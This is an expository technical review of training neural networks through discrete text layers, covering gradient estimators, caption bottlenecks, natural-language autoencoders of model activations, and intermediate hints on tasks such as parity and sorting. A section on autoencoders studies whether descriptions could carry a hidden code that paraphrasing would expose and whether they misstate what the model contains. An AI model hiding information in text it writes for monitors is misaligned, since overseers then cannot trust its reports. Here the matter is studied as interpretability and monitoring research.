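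Text is harder to train through than a yes-or-no layer because changing one word can alter all the words after it, and the loss can be computed only when the text is complete. Having a correct text for every training example would remove this difficulty, as concept labels do for a yes-or-no layer, but most datasets contain no such texts.

Averages offer a way around the problem. Let p_φ(z|x) be the probability that a model with weights φ writes the text *z* for input *x*, and let R(z) be the reward for that text, such as the negative of the final loss. The average reward is

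J(φ) = Σ_z p_φ(z|x)·R(z)

Unlike the loss for a single text, this average changes smoothly with φ, because the probabilities do. The sum has one term for every possible text, which is too many to compute exactly, so training has to estimate the gradient.

### Estimating the gradient from samples

The score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, uses the identity ∇p = p·∇log p to rewrite the gradient as an average over sampled texts:

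∇J(φ) = E_z[(R(z) − b)·∇log p_φ(z|x)]

The model writes a text and receives a reward. If the reward is higher than the baseline *b*, training makes every word in that text more likely, and if it is lower, less likely. A constant baseline doesn't change the average update, because ∇log p averages to zero. The estimator needs only the value of the reward, so the reward can come from a computer program or a human rater. The estimate is noisy because every word gets credit or blame for the whole text.

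Suppose a text consists of 100 independent choices between "0" and "1", each with probability 0.5, and the reward is the number of 1s. A weight θ_i sets the probability of a 1 in choice *i* through the usual S-shaped curve, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ_i)). Raising θ_i increases the average reward at a rate of p(1 − p) = 0.25, which is the true gradient. The estimate from a single text is

(R − b)·(z_i − 0.5)

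R is about 50 and the second factor is +0.5 or −0.5, so without a baseline the estimate is near +25 or −25. Its average is the true gradient, 0.25, but its standard deviation is about 25, a hundred times as large. Setting *b* to 50 reduces the standard deviation to about 2.5. Even then, a single estimate has the right sign 50% of the time, has the wrong sign 42% of the time, and is exactly zero 8% of the time.

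Averaging over *n* texts divides the standard deviation by √n. The table shows how many texts it takes to reduce the standard deviation to the size of the gradient.

| Choices per text | Texts needed without a baseline | Texts needed with a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 109 | 9 |
| 100 | 10,099 | 99 |
| 500 | 250,499 | 499 |

With a baseline, the number of texts needed grows in proportion to the length of the text, rather than with the square of the length. Even so, this standard of accuracy is low. With 100 choices and a baseline, an average over 99 texts still has the wrong sign about one time in six. Reducing the error to a tenth of the gradient takes about 10,000 texts with a baseline and a million without.

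A training run doesn't need this much sampling at every step, because the same texts provide estimates for all 100 weights at once and the errors of many small steps partly cancel. Noise still slows training. In Bottou and Bousquet's formula, the number of steps grows in proportion to ν, the gradient noise term. Real text is also harder than the example, because a word's value depends on the words around it and nobody knows the best baseline in advance.

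All of the noise in the example comes from the other 99 choices. If each choice had its own reward of z_i and a baseline of 0.5, the estimate would be (z_i − 0.5)², which is 0.25 every time, so a single text would give the exact gradient.

### Replacing the missing slope

The straight-through estimator avoids most of this noise by using a false slope. It represents the chosen token as a vector *z* with a 1 in the token's position and 0 everywhere else. The forward calculation uses the real token, while the backward calculation treats *z* as if it were equal to the vector of probabilities *p*:

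forward: z = chosen token; backward: ∂L/∂p is set to ∂L/∂z

In the 100-choice example, this gives exactly 0.25 each time, because the reward is a plain sum. With other losses, the estimate can be wrong on average. Suppose *z* is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and the loss is (z − 0.4)². The loss is 0.36 when *z* is 1 and 0.16 when *z* is 0, so it is best to always choose 0. The true slope of the average loss with respect to *p* is 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20.

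The straight-through estimator uses the slope of the loss curve at the chosen value, which is 1.2 at *z* = 1 and −0.8 at *z* = 0. The average slope is 2*p* − 0.8. At *p* = 0.2 the average is −0.4, so training raises *p* when it should lower it. Training settles at *p* = 0.4 with an average loss of 0.24, while the best possible loss is 0.16. More samples cannot correct this, because the estimator relies on the shape of the loss between 0 and 1, even though *z* is always either 0 or 1.

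Gumbel-softmax replaces each token with a blend of tokens:

e = softmax((log p + g)/τ)

The softmax function turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The vector *g* contains independent random numbers from the Gumbel distribution. With this distribution, each token has the largest entry of log *p* + *g* with exactly the probability that *p* gives it. Picking the largest entry would therefore draw a real token from *p*, and the softmax is a smooth substitute for that pick.

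The temperature τ controls how close the blend comes to a single token. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 0.1 gives the first token more than 99.9% of the weight. A temperature of 1 gives weights of 67%, 24% and 9%, and a temperature of 10 gives 37%, 33% and 30%.

At low temperatures, the Gumbel-softmax slope is nearly zero for most draws and very steep for a few, so the training signal becomes noisy again. Raising the temperature smooths the slope, but the later layers then learn from mixtures of words that no sentence can express. These layers may perform worse when they receive whole words, and during training the exact proportions of the mixture can pass them information that the text would not contain. Both Gumbel-softmax and the straight-through estimator also require the slope of whatever reads the text, which a human rater cannot supply.

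### Captions between a photograph and its class

Yamaguchi and Nishida (2024), in *Explanation Bottleneck Models*, used Gumbel-softmax to train a captioner and a classifier together. They started from BLIP, a network already trained to caption photographs. An encoder turns the photograph into vectors, a decoder generates text from them, and a classifier predicts the class. The datasets have class labels but no reference captions, so the decoder has to learn from the classification loss, which reaches it through the generated words.

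With this loss alone, the text collapsed. The decoder described a flycatcher with a row of 2s and a lynx by repeating the word "when". Yamaguchi and Nishida therefore added a penalty that keeps the text fluent:

L = L_class + λ·R, where R = −log p_φ(e_p|x)

Here *e_p* is the caption that a frozen copy of the original decoder generates for the same photograph. The penalty grows as the trained decoder assigns that caption a lower probability. This keeps the decoder's captions close to ordinary ones but still allows some details that help with classification.

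The penalty also improved accuracy. On the birds, the full system scored 81.0%, compared with 61.9% without the penalty and 68.0% when the classifier used captions from the frozen BLIP. The decoder without the penalty started out as BLIP and could have stayed unchanged, so its low score cannot come from a limit on what text can express. Either training went wrong or the decoder overfitted the training photographs. Too strong a penalty reduced accuracy, which on photographs of cars peaked at 89.5% with λ = 0.1 and fell to 87.6% with λ = 1.

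Temperature mattered less. In a separate set of runs on the cars, lowering it gradually from 10 gave 88.7%, while keeping it at 10 gave 86.7%. At the published rate, the temperature takes about 23,000 training steps to fall from 10 to 1. On the smaller datasets, the classifier therefore learned from blends of words for much of the run but was tested on whole words.

The classifier also receives image features that bypass the text, so none of these figures measures a true bottleneck. When Yamaguchi and Nishida replaced the bird captions with random tokens, accuracy fell to 44.4%, far above the 0.5% expected from guessing. They also trained text-only classifiers and repeated the experiments with LLaVA, a larger vision-language model. The table gives accuracies for BLIP and for a version of LLaVA built on the language model Vicuna.

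| Task | Image network without text | BLIP, text and image | BLIP, text only | LLaVA, text and image | LLaVA, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 77.9% | 74.1% | 24.4% | 82.1% | 68.6% |
| Birds | 83.5% | 81.0% | 19.5% | 84.9% | 82.3% |
| Cars | 90.1% | 89.5% | 27.6% | 93.9% | 86.7% |
| ImageNet (1,000 everyday classes) | 65.2% | 67.8% | 18.3% | 74.4% | 73.7% |

The image network is BLIP's own encoder, fine-tuned end to end, so it is a fair baseline only for the BLIP columns. The text-only bottleneck scored 47 to 64 percentage points below that baseline. But LLaVA's 82.3% on the birds shows that text can contain nearly all the information the classifier needs. BLIP's 19.5% is therefore due to uninformative captions rather than a limit of language.

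Training through the text made the captions more informative. With frozen captions, the text-only BLIP classifier got 5.5% of the birds right, so training more than tripled its accuracy. An earlier version of LLaVA improved from 75.2% to 80.9% on the same task. It's unclear how much more BLIP could have improved, because a small decoder, noisy or biased gradients, and the fluency penalty could each have limited its accuracy.

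Removing the image features from the LLaVA version lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on ImageNet and 2.6 points on the birds, but by about 7 points on the cars and 13 on the aircraft. Even the small losses call for some caution, because the design doesn't stop a caption from naming the species. The text layer would then contain the answer instead of the reasons for it.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) avoids the gradient problem by training the two stages separately. A frozen vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, writes five captions for each photograph, or three for ImageNet. A program then replaces class names and broader category terms with a neutral phrase such as "the object". A text classifier learns to predict the class from the edited captions alone.

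Training the classifier is an ordinary supervised task because no gradient has to pass through the text. But this also means the captioner cannot learn which details matter. It follows a fixed prompt that lists attributes to describe, such as colour, shape and texture. If the prompt leaves out something important, training the classifier cannot add it to the captions.

The system scored 96.4% on CIFAR-10, 76.9% on the birds and 73.9% on ImageNet. Cagliyan and colleagues compare it only with other bottleneck models, so these scores don't measure how much the text layer lowers accuracy. BLIP's fine-tuned image network scored higher on the birds and lower on ImageNet, but it is a smaller model with different pretraining.

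The comparison with HybridCBM, a concept model that works with image-derived vectors, suggests that captions lose visual detail on some tasks. On photographs of flowers, the caption model scored 84.2% and HybridCBM scored 99.2%. On food, the caption model was slightly ahead, with 93.7% against 92.6%. The two systems use different vision models, so the gap on flowers may not come entirely from using captions.

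Cagliyan and colleagues describe their design as free of leakage because the classifier sees only words and cannot influence the captioner. This prevents the two stages from developing a shared code. But censoring species names doesn't stop the captioner from inferring a bird's markings from its species, as concept models did with the voted labels.

### How much of an activation fits into words

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to express a network's internal state in general, whereas a captioner has to convey only enough for one task. An autoencoder is a network trained to convert its input into another form and then rebuild the input from that form. Theirs converts an activation from one of Anthropic's Claude models into English text and back.

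The process uses three copies of a language model. The target model stays frozen, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains. While the target reads some text, researchers record its activation vector *h* at one position in a middle-to-late layer. The verbaliser receives *h* in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description *z* of less than 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced *h*, reads the description and outputs an estimate ĥ. Training minimises the average squared distance:

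L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, because it reads words but doesn't choose any. The verbaliser affects the loss only through the words it picks, so it needs reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller distance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used GRPO to train their autoencoders on open models. This algorithm samples several descriptions of the same activation and compares each one's reward with the group's average, which serves as the baseline, as in the 100-choice example.

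Reinforcement learning needs a reasonable starting point, but unmodified copies of the target model wrote nonsense because they had never received an activation in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both networks a warm start. They recorded activations at the ends of text snippets and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model might be tracking at each of those points. They then trained the verbaliser to produce the descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse.

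They measured success by the share of variance that the reconstruction recovers:

share recovered = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start usually reached 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the evaluated autoencoders.

Progress slowed as training went on, with each doubling of the number of steps adding about the same amount to the share recovered. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising the share from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or about 580 processor-hours, excluding the warm start.

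These results measure how much information text can carry, but not whether learning through text is harder, because the target model had already learned without a bottleneck before the autoencoder was trained. A model with a text layer from the start might organise its knowledge in a way that is easier to put into words, so the recovery figures could be too pessimistic for it. It might also fail to learn some of what the target model learned, and an autoencoder trained on the target model cannot detect that loss.

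The share of variance is also an imperfect measure, because a feature that barely changes the activation can determine the model's answer, and much of the variance may have no effect on the answer. A better test is to put the reconstruction back into the target model and check whether the model still behaves as expected.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this on a small scale with a rhyme. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to end the second line with "rabbit", and the verbaliser's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the original activation. When they scaled up this difference enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the model most often rhymed with "mouse" or "house", although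 the intervention worked only about half the time.

Adding a difference to an activation leaves the original in place, including everything missing from the description. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction comes closer to a real bottleneck. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the edited description, Opus 4.6's behaviour did not change. In the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when made at the layer where earlier work had located rhyme planning.

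They suggest that the plan in Opus 4.6 may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too imprecise. The success on Haiku 3.5 is also limited evidence, because the replacement changed only one position and the model could still use its original activations everywhere else. In a full bottleneck, every activation at that layer would have to pass through words, and the reconstruction errors could add up.

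### The objective does not require readable text

A description earns a high reward if the reconstructor can use it, whether or not a person can. In some early runs without the warm start, the verbaliser's output degenerated into garbled text while the share of recovered variance went up. The readable text in the later runs therefore depended on the warm start and a penalty as well as the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the penalty as comparing the verbaliser's next-token probabilities with those it had just after the warm start. Its purpose is similar to that of the fluency penalty in Explanation Bottleneck Models.

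Text that reads well could still contain a hidden code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the descriptions, much as Kaplan had proposed doing with the text between layers, and by reordering their points and translating them into French. These changes lowered the share recovered only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. Summarising each description in two or three sentences lowered it substantially, but a short summary also removes ordinary information. The tests give little sign of a code that depends on exact wording, though they don't establish that the descriptions are true.

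The descriptions often contain false claims about the target model's input text. The rate of such claims stayed roughly flat during training, while writing quality fell steadily. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average. A false description can still help reconstruction if it names the right general topic. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbaliser named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

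A test by Chalnev, who independently developed a related system, shows that a successful round trip guarantees little. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But identifying one item in a thousand takes only about 10 bits of information, so a description can succeed while leaving out or misstating most of what the activation contains. Simple linear classifiers applied directly to the activations sorted them into categories better than Chalnev's system did.

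In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked how useful the written descriptions were over the course of training. They trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B, an open model, for 500 rounds of reinforcement learning with eight descriptions in each group. The descriptions carried information that the model had trouble reporting. For almost every way of phrasing the question, Qwen3-8B was better at identifying a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or a book's historical period from the descriptions than from the original text.

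All of their evaluations improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a mental calculation. Bazzani and Mossing point out that a verbaliser could satisfy the objective by repeating the original text word for word. Further training may therefore replace details that help a reader with ones that help reconstruction.

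The researchers also tried rewarding the descriptions for true claims and penalising false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Applying it only in a final 50 rounds made the claims substantially more accurate and left most other evaluations about the same. However, the descriptions became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had artificially added to the activations.

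## How intermediate targets make hard tasks learnable, and when they mislead

Training through text is slow partly because the learner gets a single score for a whole passage. An intermediate target, or hint, is a label for a step on the way to the answer, and it gives the layers before that step their own error signal. Supporters of readable layers expect these targets to help learning more than the readability constraint hurts it, at least on tasks whose steps people already know how to describe.

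### Bengio's argument from human learning

People routinely learn ideas, such as the Riemann integral, that hardly anyone would discover alone. Bengio (2012), in *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima*, explains this by analogy with neural networks. He assumes that a brain learns through small changes to its connections that gradually improve some objective, much as gradient descent does. Such a learner can get stuck at what Bengio calls an effective local minimum, a point where no small change brings visible progress. He adds "effective" because a path to a better solution may exist that the learner's method cannot find.

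He also assumes that abstract concepts require many stages of computation, and that learners get stuck more often as the number of stages grows. If so, one person is unlikely to discover an abstract concept by chance. According to his "guided learning hypothesis", signals from other people act as hints about what the inner stages should compute, which makes the concept much easier to learn.

Bengio's evidence came from the artificial networks of the time. When researchers trained all the layers together from random starting weights, deeper networks did worse on new data. They did better if each layer had first learned, without labels, to capture the patterns in its own input. Networks prepared this way reached a region of solutions that the others never did, and no two runs ended at the same solution. He inferred that training has a huge number of poor stopping points and that the starting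 weights largely determine where a learner ends up.

There is much less evidence for the claims about brains, and Bengio notes that some of them would be ethically difficult to test directly. The observation about depth is also dated. In *Knowledge Matters*, Gülçehre and Bengio (2016) acknowledged that fairly deep networks were by then training very successfully on large labelled datasets, although they thought this depended on the task.

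In Bengio's account, a child gets the hints when a parent says something about a scene they are both looking at. The child learns to predict the parent's words as well as the scene, and the prediction errors train the higher stages of the child's brain. Speech carries very few bits, so it helps most when the parent mentions something useful that the child doesn't already know.

In this story, the child's later reasoning doesn't have to pass through words. The argument therefore supports using human labels as a training signal, but leaves open whether the answer should depend on them. It also requires a teacher who already has the concept. Bengio thinks cultures build up such concepts over generations, as people recombine ideas they learned from others. A network trained on a problem that nobody knows how to break into steps has no such teacher.

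### Three shapes in a picture

Gülçehre and Bengio designed an artificial task to test the guided learning hypothesis. Each 64×64-pixel image contains three pentominoes, shapes made of five joined squares. The shapes come in ten types and may be rotated by quarter turns or doubled in size. The network must determine whether all three are the same type.

The lower part of the network processes each of the 64 cells of an 8 × 8 grid separately and outputs 11 numbers per cell. The upper part turns these 704 numbers into a yes-or-no answer. To train with hints, Gülçehre and Bengio first trained the lower part to classify each cell by the type of shape it contained or as empty. They then trained the upper part on the resulting probabilities. Researchers would now call this a sequentially trained concept bottleneck with soft concepts.

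For comparison, they trained a network with the same two-part structure end to end, using only the yes-or-no answers. Both networks have the narrow layer, so the comparison measures how much the labels help, but not how much the layer itself hinders learning. The table gives error rates on new images, where guessing would give 50%.

| Training images | With hints | Without hints |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30.7% | 48.6% |
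| 40,000 | 3.1% | 36.0% |
| 80,000 | 0.01% | 12.4% |

Most of the standard methods tested, including decision trees and convolutional networks, stayed close to 50% error. Without hints, a larger hidden layer and an extensive search over settings reduced the error on 80,000 images to 6.7%.

Both networks in the table fitted their training images almost perfectly, so the gap between them on test images is estimation error. Without hints, the network learned a solution that worked on its training images but failed on others. Gülçehre and Bengio also found evidence of an optimisation problem. When they trained a network without hints on a stream of new images, so that it could not memorise any, its error was still 27.5% after about a million images.

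That figure depended on a step that rescales each number in the middle layer to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The step gives the network no information about pentominoes, but a similar network without it learned nothing, remaining at 50.1% after 1.58 million images.

Hints helped even when they were used only briefly. In one run, the network trained with hints for one pass through 40,000 images, after which its error on new images was 39%. It then trained without hints, and by the 18th pass its error was zero. The early hints apparently moved the weights to a region from which ordinary training could succeed.

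Nobody had to label the images by hand in this experiment, because the program that drew them could also generate the labels. For 40,000 images, the hints amount to 2.56 million cell labels, compared with 40,000 yes-or-no answers. A human annotator could skip the empty cells, but the network with hints would still learn from much more information.

How a description divides up the facts also matters. Gülçehre and Bengio replaced the pixels in each cell with a symbolic description, so the network no longer had to recognise shapes. When the description listed type, rotation and size separately, an ordinary network learned the task with no errors. When it used a separate code for each of the 80 combinations, the same kind of network got 22.5% of new examples wrong. Both descriptions contain the same information, but listing the type separately makes it much easier to see that two shapes have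 the same type.

### Solving the task without hints

Gülçehre and Bengio asked whether a network without guidance might eventually solve the task, and two years later one did. In *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, Ramapuram and Webb (2018) combined four general-purpose techniques: a rescaling method called batch normalisation, a newer activation function, a better way of choosing the starting weights, and the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each weight. Their network had 98.5% fewer weights than the earlier one, and its error was 1% with the set of 80,000 images. With 486,000 images, it solved the task completely. They also found that a reproduction of the earlier network made progress when trained for more than a thousand passes through the data.

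So the hints reduced the labelled answers and training time this task required, but they were not necessary. They had seemed necessary largely because of the training methods of 2013, when the study first appeared. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) returned to a version with two shapes and tested networks on types absent from training. Again without hints, networks needed far fewer training shapes when they learned in a "rich" regime, in which training substantially reshapes the internal features.

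Ramapuram and Webb then made the problem harder with their All-Pairs task, in which the network must decide whether all the symbols in an image can be split into matching pairs. Each image contains an even number of symbols. With eight symbols drawn from four types, the well-known image network ResNet-34 averaged 79% accuracy after training on 100 million examples. A human expert made one mistake in 100 images.

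A simple network solved this version easily when given the number of symbols of each type. Ramapuram and Webb used that finding to design TypeNet, an image network that measures how well each part of the image matches a set of learned patterns and adds up the matches across the image. TypeNet reached 100% without symbol labels, but no method they tried fully solved the version with 14 symbols drawn from seven types.

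TypeNet didn't get hints, but its designers knew that counting was a useful intermediate step and built a network suited to it. A network that succeeds without hints may therefore still depend on its designers' knowledge of the steps, which can enter through the architecture as well as through labels.

### A gradient that barely depends on the target

Better training methods made the pentomino task learnable, but they may not do the same for every task of this kind. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) proved a limit that holds for any architecture trained by gradient descent. Their main example is parity, where the label is +1 if an even number of bits in a secret subset of the input are 1, and −1 otherwise. With 20 input bits, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible subsets.

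This problem is hard for gradient descent even when there is enough data and the network can represent the solution. About 25 random examples are usually enough to identify the subset, and a computer can find it almost instantly by solving linear equations. A network with one moderately wide hidden layer can represent the answer. But when Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained such networks by gradient descent, accuracy fell as the number of bits grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

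The gradient shows why. Let p_w(x) be the output of a network with weights *w*, and let *h* be the target function. For the loss ½(p_w(x) − h(x))², the gradient is

∇F_h(w) = E[p_w(x)·∇p_w(x)] − E[h(x)·∇p_w(x)]

The first average is the same whatever the target is. Only the second depends on *h*, and it measures how well the target correlates with the changes in output that small changes to the weights would cause. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. One function cannot correlate strongly with many uncorrelated functions at once: its squared correlations with all of them add up to no more than its own mean square. Sharing that total among all the candidates gives the theorem:

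E_h‖∇F_h(w) − ∇̄F(w)‖² ≤ G(w)² / |H|

Here ∇̄F(w) is the average gradient over all candidate targets, and |H| is the number of candidates. G(w)² is an upper bound on the mean squared size of ∇p_w(x), so G(w) sets the gradient's scale. The theorem requires that the candidates be uncorrelated with one another and that each have a mean square of at most 1. It also covers a common family of classification losses, provided the targets are +1 or −1.

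Because the theorem concerns a squared distance, the typical size of the signal is at most G(w)/√|H|:

| Unknown target | Candidates | Upper limit on the typical signal |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of any subset of 30 bits | 1,073,741,824 | G/32,768 |
| Parity of any subset of 20 bits | 1,048,576 | G/1,024 |
| Parity of two of the 20 bits | 190 | G/14 |

If the gradient from one random example has a spread of about G, averaging over *n* examples reduces the noise to about G/√n. Reducing the noise to the limit on the signal therefore takes about as many examples as there are candidates, which is about a million if the target can be any subset of 20 bits and 190 if it must be a pair of those bits.

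A teacher can split the problem into a series of smaller ones by labelling the parity of two relevant bits, then of three, and so on. Each step combines two values that are already available. Even if all 20 bits are relevant, there are only 19 steps, and in the last one the learner has at most 703 pairs to choose from. The limit on the signal therefore never falls below about G/27.

These figures are upper limits, so the signal for the full parity must be tiny, but the signal for a pair may also be too small to learn from. The theorem also assumes that the target is chosen at random from the candidates. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a known target can be much easier to learn. For example, a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits.

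Most practical tasks are also easier to learn than parity because partial solutions help. Learning to detect one useful feature slightly improves a bird classifier's accuracy, so the gradient favors learning that feature. In a parity problem with 20 relevant bits, by contrast, knowing only 19 of them is no better than guessing.

### Adding labels for the slope of a line

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also compared end-to-end training with decomposition on images. Each example consists of *k* small pictures, each showing a straight line that slopes up or down. The label is the parity of the slopes, meaning whether an odd or even number of the lines slope down.

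One convolutional network gave each picture a score between 0 and 1, and a second network turned the *k* scores into an answer. End-to-end training used only the final label. The decomposition approach also trained each score to match the slope of the line in its picture. Both versions had the same narrow layer, with one number per picture.

With the slope labels, the network reached good accuracy within 2,500 training steps at every value of *k* tested. The end-to-end version succeeded with one or two pictures but failed completely with three or more, even after 20,000 steps. With one picture, the final label is the slope, so both versions receive the same information.

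Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated the ratio of signal to noise in the picture-scoring network's gradient. With three pictures and no slope labels, the ratio was so small that rounding in the computer's arithmetic might hide the signal. They also proved that the signal shrinks exponentially as *k* grows in a simplified version with random inputs and linear rules.

They note that Gülçehre and Bengio's experiment has a similar structure, but they disagree that local minima explain the result. They think the network stalls because its gradients contain hardly any information. A better optimiser may get a network out of a bad region, but it cannot recover information that the gradients barely contain. An intermediate label can help because it supplies a new signal.

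### Proofs that the right steps are enough

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) shows that training on intermediate steps can make some tasks efficiently learnable even though no efficient method can learn them end to end. The network reads the input followed by the results of those steps, and learns to produce each result from what came before. This had to be shown separately, because the failure of end-to-end training does not establish that step-by-step training succeeds.

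The theorem applies when the task breaks down into steps that each depend on only a fixed number of earlier results, and the number of steps is polynomial in the input length. The parity chain meets these conditions, since every step combines two values. The training data must also include the correct steps.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved a related result for a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the architecture behind today's language models. They arranged the steps as a tree. With eight relevant bits, the model first computes the parity of each of four pairs, then of each of two groups of four, and then of all eight. Training uses each of these parities as a label.

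The proof works because most combinations cancel out. If odd and even are written as −1 and +1, the parity of a group of four bits equals the product of the parities of its two pairs. Multiplying the wrong values leaves some random bits unmatched, so the product is uncorrelated with the target, apart from sampling error. The gradient therefore points clearly towards the correct pair, and a single update can be enough.

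That speed depends on teacher forcing, where the model always receives the correct results of earlier steps during training instead of its own. Kim and Suzuki also showed that a model can learn efficiently from its own earlier outputs, but only with additional data for checking whether the steps are sound. The training loss still includes the labels for the intermediate parities.

After training, a model can rely only on its own outputs, so mistakes can build up. If each of the 19 steps in a 20-bit parity is right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, the final answer is right only 84% of the time.

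*How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) extends this line of work to strings of the letters a and b, where the task is to decide whether the number of b's is even. It proves that gradient descent with teacher forcing trains a one-layer transformer to solve the task in steps. Every letter counts, so there is no secret subset to find. The obstacle is that a transformer cannot recognise parity in a single pass, according to earlier work cited in the paper. Written steps help here by adding computation, which reduces approximation error, whereas in the secret-subset problem they make the search easier.

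The same study describes a way to solve the task without labels for the intermediate parities. A transformer first learns a simpler task, which amounts to deciding whether the first and last letters of a string match. It then repeatedly compares its running result with the next letter, writing "a" if they match and "b" if they differ. For the string "bba", it compares "b" with "b" and gets "a", then compares "a" with "a" and gets "a", which means that the number of b's is even. A skill learned on one task can replace step labels on another if someone notices how the tasks are related.

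All results based on step labels assume a teacher who knows the right steps. In the secret-subset problem, such labels reveal most of the answer, because labels for the parity of two relevant bits narrow 190 candidate pairs to one after a handful of examples. Anyone who could write those labels could also write a short program that solves the task. The theorems are more relevant where people can label the steps in individual cases but can't state the full rule, as when a radiologist recognises a bone spur.

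### When networks learn from textbook algorithms

Textbook algorithms seem ideal for step-by-step supervision, because their steps are known exactly and a computer can generate the labels. Veličković and colleagues used this idea in their 2022 CLRS benchmark, which covers 30 algorithms. For every training example, it provides the input, the output and hints that describe the algorithm's state after each step.

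*From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) gives two reasons why hints are central to the design. First, all correct sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list, so the outputs alone can't teach a network to follow a particular one. Second, the hints are supposed to teach a rule for moving from one step to the next. If that rule doesn't depend on the length of the list, a network trained on short lists can apply it more times to sort longer ones.

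In practice, the benefit proved unreliable. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi et al., 2022) reported that hints mostly lowered accuracy on inputs unlike those in training. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, 2023) trained networks on inputs and outputs alone, with some changes to the architecture and an extra objective that needed no step labels. Their networks were competitive with those trained on the algorithms' steps, and considerably better at sorting.

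Mylonas and Spyropoulos looked for an explanation inside the standard CLRS network. They trained it on insertion sort, which takes one number at a time and moves it left past larger numbers until it reaches its place. The network has one node for each number in the list. At every step, each node exchanges messages with all the others, and the network predicts the next hint. The training loss adds the errors in all the hints to the error in the final output:

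L = L_output + Σ_t L_hint(t)

Over 1,000 training steps, the output loss fell quickly while the hint loss hardly changed. The accuracy of a typical hint stayed low throughout. A researcher tracking only the total loss could easily have missed this, because the total fell too.

They then took the part of the network that produces the final output and applied it to the network's internal state after each step. They tested this on 64 lists of 16 numbers. The table compares how many lists came out sorted with how many insertion sort had finished.

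| After step | Sorted according to the network's internal state | Finished by insertion sort |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 0 |
| 4 | 32 | 0 |
| 10 | 52 | 0 |
| 14 | not reported | 5 |
| 15 | not reported | 64 |

The network had usually computed the answer long before the algorithm it was supposed to imitate would have, which Mylonas and Spyropoulos call "rush-to-output" behaviour. They caution that the test does not identify which procedure the network used.

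A likely reason is the network's structure. Each node receives information from all the others, so it can compare its number with the whole list at once and find its position by counting the smaller numbers. Insertion sort was designed for a computer that makes one comparison at a time. Its intermediate states, though correct, poorly describe the easiest method for a network that makes all the comparisons in parallel.

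The study is weaker evidence that the hints did harm. It covers one algorithm and a short training run, and its diagnosis does not compare the network with an otherwise identical one trained without hints. More training might also have reduced the hint loss.

### Forcing the network to follow the steps

Mylonas and Spyropoulos next built a network that could not use the shortcut. Each number can exchange messages and swap places only with its immediate neighbours. Each position in the list has one of six named roles, such as the number being inserted or the one to its left. After every step, the network must reduce its internal state to these roles. It carries forward only the roles and the numbers themselves, so the roles form a strict explanation bottleneck between steps.

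The network trained only on lists of 16 numbers, with teacher forcing, and then sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 numbers correctly. A random list of 128 numbers requires about 4,000 swaps on average. A network that got each swap right 99.9% of the time would sort only about 2% of such lists without a mistake, so this one must have learned the rule almost exactly.

This success needed one more intermediate target. The right time for a position to start inserting the next number may depend on what has just happened in a distant part of the list. An extra node in the network collects this information, and Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained it to indicate whether the current insertion was finished. When they removed that target but kept all the others, the network sorted no lists correctly, even at a length of 16.

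The extra node still had access to everything it needed, so the failure was probably one of optimisation, like the failure of end-to-end training on the line pictures. A bottleneck can thus make the network more dependent on its hints. The constrained network failed completely when a single important hint was missing, while the standard network could sort lists without using the hints.

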